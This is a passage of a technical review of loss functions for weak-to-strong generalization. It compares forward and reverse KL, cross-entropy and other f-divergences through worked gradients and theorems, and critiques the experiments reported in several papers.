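The paper recommends combining the two losses. One method applies reverse cross-entropy to the least confident labels and ordinary cross-entropy to the rest, and another adds the two losses with fixed weights. In each of the 17 pairs, one of these methods had the highest accuracy, up to 3.4 points above ordinary cross-entropy. But the published figures are the best of four settings for the first method and the best of five for the second, while the two losses on their own had no settings to choose from. Some leads are also tiny, such as 0.05 points on a test set of 4,000 examples. The tables omit the supervisors' accuracies, so they don't show how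 far any student surpassed its supervisor.

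## How each divergence treats confident and doubtful labels

Besides their theorem, Yao and colleagues give an intuitive argument for reverse KL. Forward KL makes the student cover every answer to which the supervisor assigns some probability, while reverse KL lets the student concentrate on those the supervisor rates most probable. Statisticians call these behaviours mass-covering and mode-seeking (a mode is a peak of a distribution).

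For example, suppose the supervisor predicts the number of heads in two tosses and gives probability 0.49 to none, 0.02 to one and 0.49 to two. The student must model both tosses with the same coin and can choose only its bias. Under forward KL it chooses a fair coin, which gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so half its probability is on the outcome to which the supervisor gives only 0.02. Under reverse KL it chooses a coin that lands on one side about 98% of the time. That puts 0.95 on one of the supervisor's two likely outcomes and almost nothing on the other.

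Yao and colleagues contrast this with distillation, where a strong model labels data for a weaker one. A strong image classifier given a picture of a cat may assign "tiger" more probability than "dog", and the weaker model learns from that difference. They argue that a weak supervisor's probabilities for unlikely answers are mostly noise, so a student should not try to match them.

### When the direction matters

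The coin example works only because the student cannot copy the supervisor exactly. If the student could choose the three probabilities freely, it would minimise KL in both directions by choosing 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. The direction therefore matters only when something prevents exact copying, such as a restricted student class, a penalty on large weights or an early end to training. Training did end early in the experiments, where students made one pass through about 4,000 examples in batches of 16, or roughly 250 updates.

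Those experiments also used questions with only two answers, so a single probability describes the whole distribution, and there are no separate peaks to choose between. The non-target probability is one minus the target probability, so it has no independent noise. This counts against Yao and colleagues' suggestion that reverse losses helped less with Pythia models because Pythia supervisors produce less noise on non-target labels. The direction of the divergence can still change how the student trades off one question against another.

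They connect the intuition to the gain through a condition on individual answers. If the student's probability always lies between the supervisor's and the target's, the student must be better than its supervisor. They expect mode-seeking to make this more likely, but training cannot enforce the condition because the loss does not contain the target. In the running example, with labels of 0.9 and 0.3 and a correct probability of 0.7, the reverse-KL student overshoots the target on the first input at 0.663, and the forward-KL student overshoots it further at 0.6. Both students still improve on the supervisor, even though neither meets the condition.

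### How strongly a label pulls on the student

For questions with two answers, we can compare the losses by their gradients. Let f be the student's probability of "yes" and z its logit, and let w and z_w be the supervisor's. The derivative of f with respect to z is f(1 − f). For forward KL, the derivative of the loss with respect to f is (f − w) / (f(1 − f)), so the gradient on the logit is

f − w

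For reverse KL, the derivative with respect to f is z − z_w, so the gradient on the logit is

f(1 − f)(z − z_w)

The table gives both for an undecided student, with f = 0.5. A negative gradient means that training raises the student's logit.

| Supervisor's label | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.100 | −0.101 |
| 0.9 | −0.400 | −0.549 |
| 0.99 | −0.490 | −1.149 |

The two gradients are almost the same for the doubtful label, 0.6, because a small difference in logits times f(1 − f) is approximately the difference in probabilities. The gap grows as the label becomes more confident. The gradient for the label 0.99 is 4.9 times as large as for 0.6 under forward KL, and 11.3 times as large under reverse KL. These ratios matter more than the absolute sizes, because changing the learning rate rescales all the gradients equally.

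The factor f(1 − f) also shrinks the gradient from every label once the student is confident. If the student predicts 0.99 and the label is 0.01, the gradient is 0.98 under forward KL but only 0.09 under reverse KL. This protects a correct student from a wrong label, but makes an early mistake harder to correct.

The extra weight reverse KL puts on confident labels helps if the supervisor is more often correct when it is more confident. Suppose the student must assign the same probability to four inputs with labels 0.99, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. Forward KL averages the probabilities and gives 0.47, so the student predicts "no". Reverse KL averages the logits and gives 0.63, so the student predicts "yes".

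| Correct answer on all four | Supervisor's cross-entropy | Forward-KL student | Reverse-KL student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.905 | 0.750 | 0.469 |
| No | 1.419 | 0.640 | 0.982 |

Both students have a lower loss than the supervisor whether the confident label is right or wrong. The reverse KL student does better than the other student when the label is right and worse when it is wrong. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases.

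In *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) produced confidently wrong labels by replacing a share of the soft labels with their complements, so that 0.99 became 0.01. With half the labels inverted, reverse KL was less accurate than cross-entropy for five of six model pairs on harmlessness data, but more accurate for five of six on helpfulness data. This is weak evidence about confident errors. If the inverted labels were chosen at random, then on average each label favors neither answer under either loss, and the results depend mostly on chance and the student's starting point. A supervisor that is confidently wrong about one kind of question would be a more relevant test, because its errors would not cancel out.

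### Reverse cross-entropy pushes towards certainty

Reverse cross-entropy, XE(F_sw‖F_w), is reverse KL plus the student's entropy. Its gradient on the logit is −f(1 − f)z_w. For an undecided student z is zero, so this is exactly the gradient of reverse KL. The two differ once the student has moved, as the gradients for a student at 0.9 show:

| Supervisor's label | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
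|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.161 | −0.036 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.198 |
| 0.99 | −0.090 | −0.216 | −0.414 |

When the label is 0.6 and the student predicts 0.9, both KL losses pull the prediction down toward the label, while reverse cross-entropy pushes it further up. Reverse cross-entropy would push the prediction up even if the label were also 0.9.

Reverse cross-entropy is linear in the student's probabilities, so a student that can represent any function minimises it by putting all its probability on the supervisor's top answer, however narrow that answer's lead. This student has the same accuracy as the supervisor, but its ordinary cross-entropy against the true labels is infinite if the supervisor's top answer is ever wrong. Copying the supervisor's soft labels would give the same accuracy with a finite ordinary cross-entropy.

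The earlier counterexample refutes the bound that Yao and colleagues state for this loss. Even if it held, the bound would be weak. For k classes, it is lower than the supervisor's loss only if that loss and KL(F_sw‖F_w) add up to more than 2 log k. For two classes, this threshold is 1.386, twice the loss from uniform guessing. Their derivation ends with ½ log k, which would halve the threshold. In a remark, they also expect the student's loss to be at least log k, which would let them drop a term, but a student with that loss does no better than uniform guessing.

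If we correct the sign error in their derivation, the student's test loss cancels out, and all that is left is

XE(F_sw‖F_w) ≤ XE(F*‖F_w)

This inequality adds nothing beyond the fact that training found the minimum. Because the target is in the class, it cannot fit the supervisor better than the student does. The overconfident student in the counterexample satisfies the inequality and is still much worse than its supervisor, so convexity and realisability give no guarantee for reverse cross-entropy.

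### Adding the student's own opinion

The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues also makes the student more certain, but it does so by reinforcing the student's own answers. Let F̂ be the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1 at some threshold. The loss is

(1 − α) XE(F_w‖F_sw) + α XE(F̂‖F_sw)

where α sets the weight of the extra term. On the language datasets, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

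On a question with two answers, the gradient is f − [(1 − α)w + αF̂]. This is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with a corrected label, (1 − α)w + αF̂, which lies between the supervisor's label w and the student's current answer F̂. With a threshold of 0.5 and α = 0.2 (the weight Yao and colleagues used), if the student gives 0.7 and the supervisor 0.4, the corrected label is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52. The student becomes less confident but still answers "yes". If the supervisor gives 0.3 instead, the corrected label is 0.44, and the student changes its answer to "no".

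At this weight, a student that can fit each label separately keeps its own answer whenever the supervisor's label is between 0.375 and 0.625. More confident labels override it. Yao, Xu and colleagues used α = 0.5, at which no label short of certainty can change such a student's answer, but they phased in the weighting over the first half of training. If the supervisor's labels dominate early, they can still correct wrong starting answers, but any wrong answers that remain become hard to change.

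When the student is undecided, the relative weight of two labels under reverse KL depends only on the supervisor's confidence. Under the confidence loss, it also depends on which answer the student already favours. This helps if pretraining has made the student right where the supervisor is doubtful, and does harm if the student started out wrong. The projection theorems do not cover this loss because F̂ changes with the student, so the labels are no longer fixed.

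Yao and colleagues also tried replacing the first cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy. The threshold at which an only slightly confident student changes its answer rises only from 0.375 to 0.378. But where the supervisor agrees with the student, both terms now push the student towards certainty, whereas in the original version the soft label limits its confidence.

Yao, Xu and colleagues claim that different divergences become equivalent once this confidence term is present, but their theorem does not imply that the choice of divergence is unimportant for a real student. For each divergence, the theorem transforms the confidence term by whatever function makes the minima match. The proof also assumes that the student can set its probabilities freely on every input.

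### Other f-divergences

The same paper compares several losses from a family called f-divergences. Each has the form

Σ Q · h(P / Q)

where P and Q are the two models' probabilities, the sum runs over the answers, and h is a convex function with h(1) = 0. Both directions of KL belong to this family. So do the following:

- Jeffreys divergence is the sum of forward and reverse KL.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL from each model to M, the average of the two models' probabilities.
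- Squared Hellinger distance is Σ(√P − √Q)².
- Pearson χ² divergence is Σ(P − Q)² / Q.
- Total variation distance is ½Σ|P − Q|. Yao, Xu and colleagues left it out of their experiments because the absolute value can make training less smooth.

Their Theorem 4.1 covers all f-divergences for which h is smooth enough and the probabilities stay away from zero. It bounds the difference between the student's error and the supervisor's by a constant times the square root of the misfit. The bound applies in both directions, so the student may do better or worse than the supervisor.

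The constant can also be very large. In a similar bound for KL by Yao and colleagues, the gain is at most √2/γ times the square root of the misfit, where γ is the lowest probability that any model gives. With their γ of 0.001, the bound allows a gain of up to 1.4 even when the misfit is one millionth.

Yao, Xu and colleagues note that assumptions such as convexity could give a stronger result. For some of these losses they do, by the argument that worked for forward KL. Suppose the student class is convex in probabilities and contains the target, and training finds the exact minimum. Choose a number a between 0 and 1, and let the student maximise

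S = average of Σ F_sw^(1−a) · F_w^a

This amounts to minimising an alpha-divergence, a family that runs from reverse KL, as a approaches 0, to forward KL, as a approaches 1. Squared Hellinger distance is the case a = ½. Since a small step from the student towards the target cannot increase S,

average of Σ F* · (F_w / F_sw)^a ≤ S

As under forward KL, Jensen's inequality turns this into a limit on the gain in ordinary cross-entropy:

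gain ≥ −(log S) / a

S is at most 1, so the gain cannot be negative. As a approaches 0, the right side approaches KL(F_sw‖F_w), the guarantee for reverse KL. As a approaches 1, it approaches zero, the guarantee for forward KL. The guarantee therefore changes gradually between the two KL theorems.

For squared Hellinger distance, the misfit is 2 − 2S. Because −2 log S is at least that large, the gain in cross-entropy is at least the misfit. In the running example, the student learns 0.628, which is between the forward-KL and reverse-KL values. Its misfit is 0.111 and its gain is 0.235.

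These assumptions also give guarantees for Jeffreys and Jensen–Shannon divergence. For Jeffreys divergence, the same step shows that the average of log(F_sw/F_w) + 1 − F_w/F_sw under the target is at least KL(F_sw‖F_w). Since 1 − 1/x is at most log x, the gain is at least half of that KL. For Jensen–Shannon divergence, the gain is at least 2 KL(F_sw‖M), where M is the average of F_sw and F_w, because M is at least √(F_sw · F_w) for every answer.

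Pearson divergence and total variation can leave the student worse than its supervisor. In these examples, the student must give every input the same probability. With the supervisor in the denominator, Pearson divergence yields 0.959 for labels of 0.99 and 0.3. If the correct probability is 0.1, the student's average cross-entropy is 2.88 and the supervisor's is 2.29. With the student in the denominator, labels of 0.9 and 0.5 yield 0.669. If the answer is always "yes", the student's cross-entropy is 0.402, slightly above the supervisor's 0.399. Total variation gives the student the median label, which is 0.9 for labels of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If the correct probability is 0.1, the student's cross-entropy is 2.08 and the supervisor's is 1.51.

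The table compares how the losses weight labels. The second column is the ratio of the gradient from a label of 0.99 to the gradient from a label of 0.6, both for an undecided student. The third column is the gradient from a label of 0.01 for a student that predicts 0.99, relative to the gradient from the same label for an undecided student. The guarantees are for ordinary cross-entropy and assume convexity in probabilities, realisability and exact minimisation.

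| Loss | Weight of confident labels | Pull on a confident opponent | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.0 | 0.04 | None |
| Forward KL | 4.9 | 2.0 | Gain ≥ 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 5.3 | 0.17 | Gain ≥ 2 KL(F_sw‖M) |
| Squared Hellinger | 6.3 | 0.31 | Gain ≥ misfit |
| Jeffreys | 8.1 | 0.65 | Gain ≥ ½ KL(F_sw‖F_w) |
| Reverse KL | 11.3 | 0.08 | Gain ≥ misfit |
| Pearson, student in denominator | 4.9 | 99 | None |
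| Pearson, supervisor in denominator | 119 | 0.08 | None |

The two Pearson rows show how much the order of the arguments can matter. Yao, Xu and colleagues write their training loss with the student first, which would put the supervisor in the denominator of the Pearson loss. But their "KL" results nearly match those for cross-entropy, as they would if the supervisor came first, so it is unclear which Pearson loss they tested.

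They report that squared Hellinger distance performed best when they inverted between 10% and 40% of the labels. One of their explanations is that this distance is bounded, which limits how much a single bad label can add to the loss. In the table, a confident label pulls much less on a student that is confident of the opposite answer, which fits this explanation. However, Jensen–Shannon divergence is also bounded and shows the same reduced pull, but it did not perform as well, so boundedness cannot be the whole reason.

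### Text generation

The intuition about modes should matter more for text generation than for yes-or-no questions, because a prompt has many possible replies and a student cannot easily match the supervisor's probability for all of them. Yao and colleagues note that reverse KL is increasingly used in distillation for text generation. Yao, Xu and colleagues tested only classification and left generation as an open question.

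The two directions of KL need different data. For forward KL, the supervisor writes replies and the student trains on them with ordinary cross-entropy. Reverse KL is an average over the student's own replies, so the student has to generate text during training, and the supervisor has to supply the probability that it would have written each reply. The gradient is the average, over replies y that the student writes, of

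log(F_sw(y) / F_w(y)) × (gradient of log F_sw(y))

Minimizing reverse KL is a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward for a reply is log F_w(y) − log F_sw(y). A language model can supply F_w(y), but a person who writes example replies cannot, so reverse KL is much harder to use with human supervisors. Dropping the term −log F_sw(y) gives reverse cross-entropy, under which an unrestricted student would learn to write only the supervisor's most likely reply.

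The reverse-KL theorem still applies in principle if we treat every possible reply, up to some maximum length, as a separate class. The set of student models must then be convex in the probabilities of whole replies, and averaging two models' next-word probabilities is not enough. Suppose one model always writes "yes yes" and another always writes "no no". An equal mixture of their whole replies produces each one half the time, but averaging their next-word probabilities also produces "yes no" a quarter of the time. To get the first mixture, the student would have to pick one of the models at random and use it for the entire reply.

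## Experiments that compare the losses

Reverse KL has the stronger guarantee, but only for student classes that are convex in probabilities, a condition that ordinary fine-tuning rarely meets. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether it still produces better students. Yao and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL on reward models and found that reverse KL usually did better, though the advantage was much clearer in one model family than in the other.

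### Reward models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families

The experiments used two chatbot-preference datasets, CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF. Each dataset supplied 4,000 examples to train the supervisor on true labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing. The models were GPT-2, in four sizes up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and Pythia, in four sizes from 70 million to 1 billion. Within each family, every smaller model supervised every larger one, so each family had six pairs, or 12 settings across the two datasets.

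In each setting, they trained students on cross-entropy, forward KL, reverse cross-entropy and reverse KL, all with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and one pass through the data. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and averaged the test accuracy.

With GPT-2, reverse KL gave a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. With Pythia, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12. If the direction made no difference and the settings were independent, the probability of 12 wins out of 12 would be 1 in 4,096, and the probability of 7 or more would be 39%. The settings are not independent, because three of the six students on each dataset were trained on the smallest model's labels. The GPT-2 result is therefore weaker evidence than the 1 in 4,096 figure implies, but it is still good evidence of a real difference.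 The Pythia result is very little evidence of one.

A count of wins does not show how large the wins were. Yao and colleagues plot the accuracies with error bars for the standard deviation over the three runs, but in the text they neither state the differences nor compare them with the error bars. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the runs share a test set, the error bars also leave out the variation due to which examples were sampled for it. For instance, if two students disagree on 5% of the 4,000 test examples, this variation alone gives the difference between their accuracies a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points.

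Yao, Xu and colleagues later ran experiments that also indicate how noisy these comparisons are. They trained some students with cross-entropy and others with forward KL, which should produce the same student. With half the labels inverted, the two accuracies differed by at most 0.05 points in 11 of 12 settings but by 0.28 points in the other, presumably because of rounding in the computation. A lead of a few tenths of a point in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

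The Pythia result may be weaker because the Pythia supervisors were more accurate. Yao and colleagues attribute it to less noise on non-target labels, but that explanation does not suit questions with only two answers. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they report that on CAI-Harmless the smallest Pythia model reached 92.45% accuracy on true labels and the smallest GPT-2 model 90.95%. The Pythia supervisor made about a sixth fewer errors, so there was less for any loss to correct. A difference this small may not explain the drop from 12 wins to 7, and nobody has tested whether it does by, for example, choosing equally accurate supervisors from both families.

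In each family, students trained on a reverse loss matched or outperformed their supervisors in 10 of the 12 settings. Yao and colleagues take this as support for their theorem and suggest that violated assumptions may explain the exceptions. But the theorem is about cross-entropy, and the experiment measured accuracy. Accuracy can fall while the loss improves, so these results neither confirm nor refute the theorem's inequality.

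On CAI-Harmless with GPT-2 models, the confidence loss consistently worked better with reverse cross-entropy than with ordinary cross-entropy. The confidence term improved accuracy only modestly, and Yao and colleagues kept its weight low because they expected the term to be unstable in small batches. They did not try the combination on the helpfulness data or with Pythia.

### Repeating the comparison

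Yao, Xu and colleagues tested seven losses on the same two datasets and GPT-2 models. On the supervisors' unaltered labels, they found most losses comparable to cross-entropy. Reverse KL and Jeffreys divergence, which contains a reverse KL term, were "more likely to outperform" it, and Jensen–Shannon divergence was marginally worse. With the confidence term added, reverse KL and Jeffreys divergence were slightly more accurate than cross-entropy in most settings. These findings agree with the earlier result, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than one might expect from 12 wins out of 12.

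Results for reverse cross-entropy have been less consistent. In the later experiments on Bregman bias and variance, it mostly did worse than ordinary cross-entropy on CAI-Harmless but did better on HH-RLHF, so its success seems to depend on the dataset, and perhaps on details of training.

The tests with inverted labels are harder to interpret. When Yao, Xu and colleagues inverted 10% to 40% of the labels, squared Hellinger distance sometimes scored 3 points higher than the next best loss. At 50%, their table shows Pearson divergence beating cross-entropy by at least a point in 7 of 12 settings and Jensen–Shannon divergence doing so in 8 of 12, although their text claims a lead that large in every setting. Each scored below cross-entropy in two settings. On the harmlessness data, every student at this noise level scored below 50%, so it had learned to prefer the wrong reply. The students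 trained with reverse KL could have scored lower there simply because they learned more from the misleading labels.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) provides a larger and more independent comparison. The student was Qwen-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, about nine times as many as the largest GPT-2. The supervisors were GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B, and the tasks were science questions (SciQ), reading comprehension (BoolQ) and commonsense reasoning (CosmosQA), all converted to yes-or-no questions. Lang and colleagues were promoting their own method and included reverse KL only as a baseline, so they had no stake in its success.

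| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor's accuracy | Cross-entropy | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Confidence loss | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 82.2 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 62.2 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 74.1 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 93.4 |
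| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 81.3 | 89.7 |

Reverse KL beat cross-entropy in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points and by 1.1 on average. Lang and colleagues report neither error bars nor repeated runs, so the smaller leads could be noise. If the comparisons were independent, six wins out of six would happen by chance once in 64 times. The confidence loss had larger but less consistent effects, from 4.3 points above cross-entropy to 3.7 below it. Jensen–Shannon divergence improved on cross-entropy by almost as much on average as reverse KL did, although Yao, Xu and colleagues had found it slightly worse. If both results are right, the benefit doesn't require putting the student's distribution first in the divergence.

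The choice of supervisor mattered far more than the choice of loss. Replacing GPT-2 with Qwen-1.8B raised the accuracy of the cross-entropy student by 9 to 15 points. Even with reverse KL, students remained 5 to 24 points below the ceiling.

Lang and colleagues' method did better than every other loss in the table. It trains the student to predict which questions it can answer correctly, then uses the student's own answers as labels for those questions and the supervisor's labels for the rest. Learning to make this prediction requires true labels from another dataset, so the result isn't a pure comparison of losses. But it suggests that deciding when to ignore the supervisor's labels can help more than changing how the student fits them.

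### Gain and misfit with a mixture of heads

Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained every student on reverse KL and checked whether each student's gain over the supervisor matched the misfit, as their theorem predicts for a mixture of many heads. They used 100 heads in the main experiments.

The synthetic tasks followed the design that Charikar and colleagues used for squared loss, with softmax heads on frozen networks and 2, 10, 50 or 100 classes. The student's representation came from pretraining on ten related tasks, so it only approximated the true one. Gain and misfit were still almost equal, though the results were noisier at 100 classes.

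In the language experiments, the smallest GPT-2 model supervised the three larger ones on BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon reviews. Mulgund and Pabbaraju left out HH-RLHF because earlier published results on it were extremely noisy, and no model appeared to do better than random guessing. Yao and colleagues used HH-RLHF as one of their two datasets, but only its single-turn helpfulness examples.

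Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. Larger students had higher misfit and lower test loss, and on every dataset except BoolQ, their accuracy rose or stayed the same as they grew. The same pattern appeared on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where AlexNet supervised students built on two DINO networks.

On the real data, however, the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspected that the target was not realisable, because even students trained on true labels had a substantial test loss. To check, they replaced the target with the predictions of the best of these students. This made the target realisable by construction, and the gain and misfit then agreed much better.

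The three-point identity shows what such a shortfall means. With two classes, gain minus misfit is the average of (F* − F_sw) times the student's logit minus the supervisor's. Write S for the best student and split F* − F_sw into (S − F_sw) and (F* − S). If the class is convex and training is exact, the part with S − F_sw cannot be negative, because S is in the class. The gain can therefore be smaller than the misfit only if

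average of (F* − S)(logit F_w − logit F_sw) > 0

This quantity is positive when the supervisor differs from the student in the same direction as the truth differs from the best possible student. In the earlier example with correct probabilities of 0.75 and 0.65, it is 0.05 × 1.522 = 0.076, which equals the amount by which the gain fell short. So the weak model's predictions probably contained some correct information that the strong model's heads could not express, and part of the misfit was the loss of that information.

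Replacing the true answers with S removes this quantity from the calculation. The better agreement supports the explanation that realisability failed, but the new score measures how much closer the student is to the best student, not to the true answers. Where the supervisor was right and S was wrong, the new score counts the supervisor's correct answer as an error.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju also varied the number of heads, using 1, 10, 50 and 100 with the largest student. On every dataset except ImageNet, the difference between misfit and gain shrank as they added heads, then levelled off. They suspect that ImageNet's 1,000 classes overwhelm the benefit of even 100 heads. The shrinking difference fits their theorem, but it could also occur because more heads let the student fit the supervisor more closely, which lowers the smallest achievable misfit. A student that copies its supervisor has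 zero misfit and zero gain, so a small difference alone doesn't show that the student improved on its supervisor.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju's ImageNet student with the larger DINO network scored above the 64.2% accuracy that Burns and colleagues reported for the same pair of models. But Burns and colleagues trained one head on cross-entropy, whereas Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained 100 heads on reverse KL, and either change could explain the improvement. A one-head student trained on reverse KL would separate the two effects. Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained one when they varied the number of heads, but for that experiment they report only the difference between misfit and gain, not the accuracy. They leave a proper benchmark of the two methods to future work.

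### Synthetic tasks in both directions

Of these experiments, only the synthetic regression tasks in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compare gain with misfit for both directions of KL. Yao and colleagues used a random 16-layer network as the true representation and tested three settings. In the first two, the supervisor had a two-layer network, and the student had either the true representation or an eight-layer network pretrained on 20 tasks. In the third, both had copies of the true network with random noise added to the weights, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the student and 3 for the supervisor.

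In all three versions, the gain was close to the misfit under either loss. This suggests that forward KL can behave as predictably as reverse KL, even where its guarantee needs an extra condition. The result doesn't show which loss produces the better student, because the two losses have measures of gain that are on different scales.

### What could explain the advantage of reverse KL

The reward-model experiments and those of Lang and colleagues do compare the two directions on the same supervisors and students. But changing the direction changes several things at once, so the experiments cannot isolate which change helped.

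One possible explanation is the effective learning rate. When the student is undecided, a confident label produces a larger gradient under reverse KL than under forward KL, 2.3 times as large for a label of 0.99. Many labels on CAI-Harmless were probably this confident, since even the smallest supervisors were over 90% accurate and reasonably well calibrated (their confidence roughly matched their accuracy). At the same nominal learning rate, the reverse-KL student may therefore have learned faster in its roughly 250 updates. Adam, a common optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, would cancel a uniform difference in scale but not one that varies between labels or changes during training. Tuning the learning rate separately for each loss would address this, but Yao and colleagues used one rate throughout, and Lang and colleagues used the default settings of OpenAI's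 published code.

Another possible explanation is that reverse KL gives extra weight to confident labels. Cross-entropy can do something similar if the experimenter softens the labels first. For example, halving the supervisor's logits turns labels of 0.99 and 0.6 into 0.91 and 0.55. When the student predicts 0.5, the more confident label then produces a gradient 8.1 times as large as the other label does, compared with 4.9 times before softening and 11.3 times under reverse KL.

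Softening can also change the student's answer. In the earlier example with labels of 0.99, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, only reverse KL led the student to answer "yes". With halved logits, the labels average 0.52, so a student trained with cross-entropy also answers "yes". If students trained on softened labels did as well as reverse-KL students, the weighting of labels would be enough to explain reverse KL's advantage, without the direction of the divergence. Sharpening the labels by doubling the logits has the opposite effect, reducing the ratio of the two gradients from 4.9 to 2.6.

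A separate problem is that reverse cross-entropy encourages overconfidence, which accuracy does not penalize. Reporting test cross-entropy alongside accuracy would show whether a more accurate student had also become much more confident in its errors, and would test the theorems more directly.

When training stops also affects the comparison. Yao and colleagues trained students on forward KL for additional epochs and found that the students' accuracy declined as they imitated the supervisor more closely. GPT-2-XL eventually fell below the 90.95% accuracy of its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model. A comparison after one epoch therefore measures each student at a single point in training, when its accuracy may already be falling, and two losses that fit the labels at different speeds will be at different stages. Lang and colleagues trained for two epochs on up to 10,000 weakly labelled examples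 and still found reverse KL ahead, so the advantage is not confined to one very short training run, although they too measured accuracy only at the end.

These experiments also differ from the theorems because they stop training early, while the theorems assume the student reaches the exact minimum of the loss. If a fully fine-tuned student can fit every label, minimizing either direction of KL makes it copy the supervisor, so any advantage of reverse KL must appear before training reaches that point. An experimenter could look for this advantage by recording accuracy and misfit throughout training and comparing students that are equally far from their supervisor.

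## What disagreement does and does not reveal about the gain

Charikar and colleagues summarize their theorem by saying that the gain is approximately the misfit. The theorem and its counterpart for reverse KL prove only that the gain is at least the misfit, provided that the student is the exact projection of its supervisor onto a convex class that contains the target. A different set of results bounds the gain above by a function of the disagreement, for any student, however it was produced. Neither set implies that a student will improve if we make it disagree more with its supervisor.

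### Disagreement without improvement

A student that copies its supervisor exactly has no gain, so improving requires some disagreement. But a student can easily disagree without improving.

Suppose a student copies its supervisor and then adds random noise to every prediction, +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Under squared loss, the disagreement is 0.01. Because the noise is independent of the supervisor's errors, it also adds 0.01 to the expected loss, so the gain is −0.01. Larger noise increases both the disagreement and the expected loss. The noise also raises expected cross-entropy, because cross-entropy is convex in the prediction.

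An undertrained student also disagrees with its supervisor. Suppose the student still gives every answer a probability of 0.5, while the supervisor gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9, which is the true probability. The supervisor's cross-entropy is then 0.325 and the student's is 0.693, so the disagreement in forward KL is 0.368 and the gain is −0.368. As the student learns the supervisor's labels, the disagreement shrinks and its predictions improve.

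Even when every assumption of the squared-loss theorem holds, a larger gain need not mean a better student. In the two-input example, the correct value is 0.7 on both inputs and the student must give both the same value. Here are three supervisors for that student:

| Supervisor's labels | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Gain | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
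| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

All three supervisors produce the same student, which answers 0.6. The gain grows down the table only because the supervisors get worse. Charikar and colleagues suggest looking for weak models that lead to large misfits, because they consider these the most effective at drawing out the strong model's existing knowledge. That would be a poor rule by itself, as the table shows, because adding noise that the student filters out raises the misfit without changing the student.

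### How large the gain can be for any student

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao and colleagues prove a limit on the gain that needs neither convexity nor realisability, nor any assumption about how training went. If every model gives every answer a probability of at least γ, then

|KL(F*‖F_w) − KL(F*‖F_sw)| ≤ C₁ √KL(F_w‖F_sw), with C₁ = (√2/γ) log(1/γ)

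The student can be better or worse than its supervisor by at most the right-hand side. Yao and colleagues see a paradox in this, because a large gain requires a large disagreement, yet training minimises disagreement.

Their proof uses a variational formula for KL, which limits how far the average of a bounded function can move when one distribution replaces another. They choose a function whose average under a model's distribution is that model's loss. But this function contains the model's own probabilities, so it differs between the student and the supervisor, and the formula covers only a single function. The theorem still holds for γ below about 0.37, because a later proof by the same group establishes a stronger result.

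That proof, in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, starts from the fact that the gain is the average of log(F_sw/F_w) under the target. Yao and colleagues replace the logarithm by F_sw/F_w − 1, which is never smaller, and then use F_w ≥ γ to bound this by |F_sw − F_w|/γ. Pinsker's inequality turns the average difference in probabilities into the square root of a KL divergence. The result is a tighter lower bound on the student's loss,

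KL(F*‖F_sw) ≥ KL(F*‖F_w) − C₂ √KL(F_w‖F_sw), with C₂ = √2/γ

and it also holds with reverse KL under the root, because the difference in probabilities is symmetric. Exchanging the roles of student and supervisor in the same steps gives an equal limit on how much worse the student can be.

In the experiments, γ was 0.001, which makes C₁ about 9,800 and C₂ about 1,400. But the log-ratio can never exceed log(1/γ), which is 6.9, so the gain can't exceed 6.9 either.

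We can improve the constant by keeping the logarithm. Let u be log(F_sw/F_w) for one answer. Because each model's probabilities add up to 1,

KL(F_w‖F_sw) = average of Σ F_w (eᵘ − 1 − u)

No term in the sum is negative, and eᵘ − 1 − u is at least u²/2 when u is positive. So on any one input, u is at most √(2KL/γ) for every answer. The gain is an average of u, so it is at most √(2/γ) times the square root of the misfit. A similar calculation gives the same limit for a deterioration.

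| Constant | Value at γ = 0.001 | Misfit below which the limit on the gain is under 6.9 |
|---|---|---|
| (√2/γ) log(1/γ) | 9,769 | 0.0000005 |
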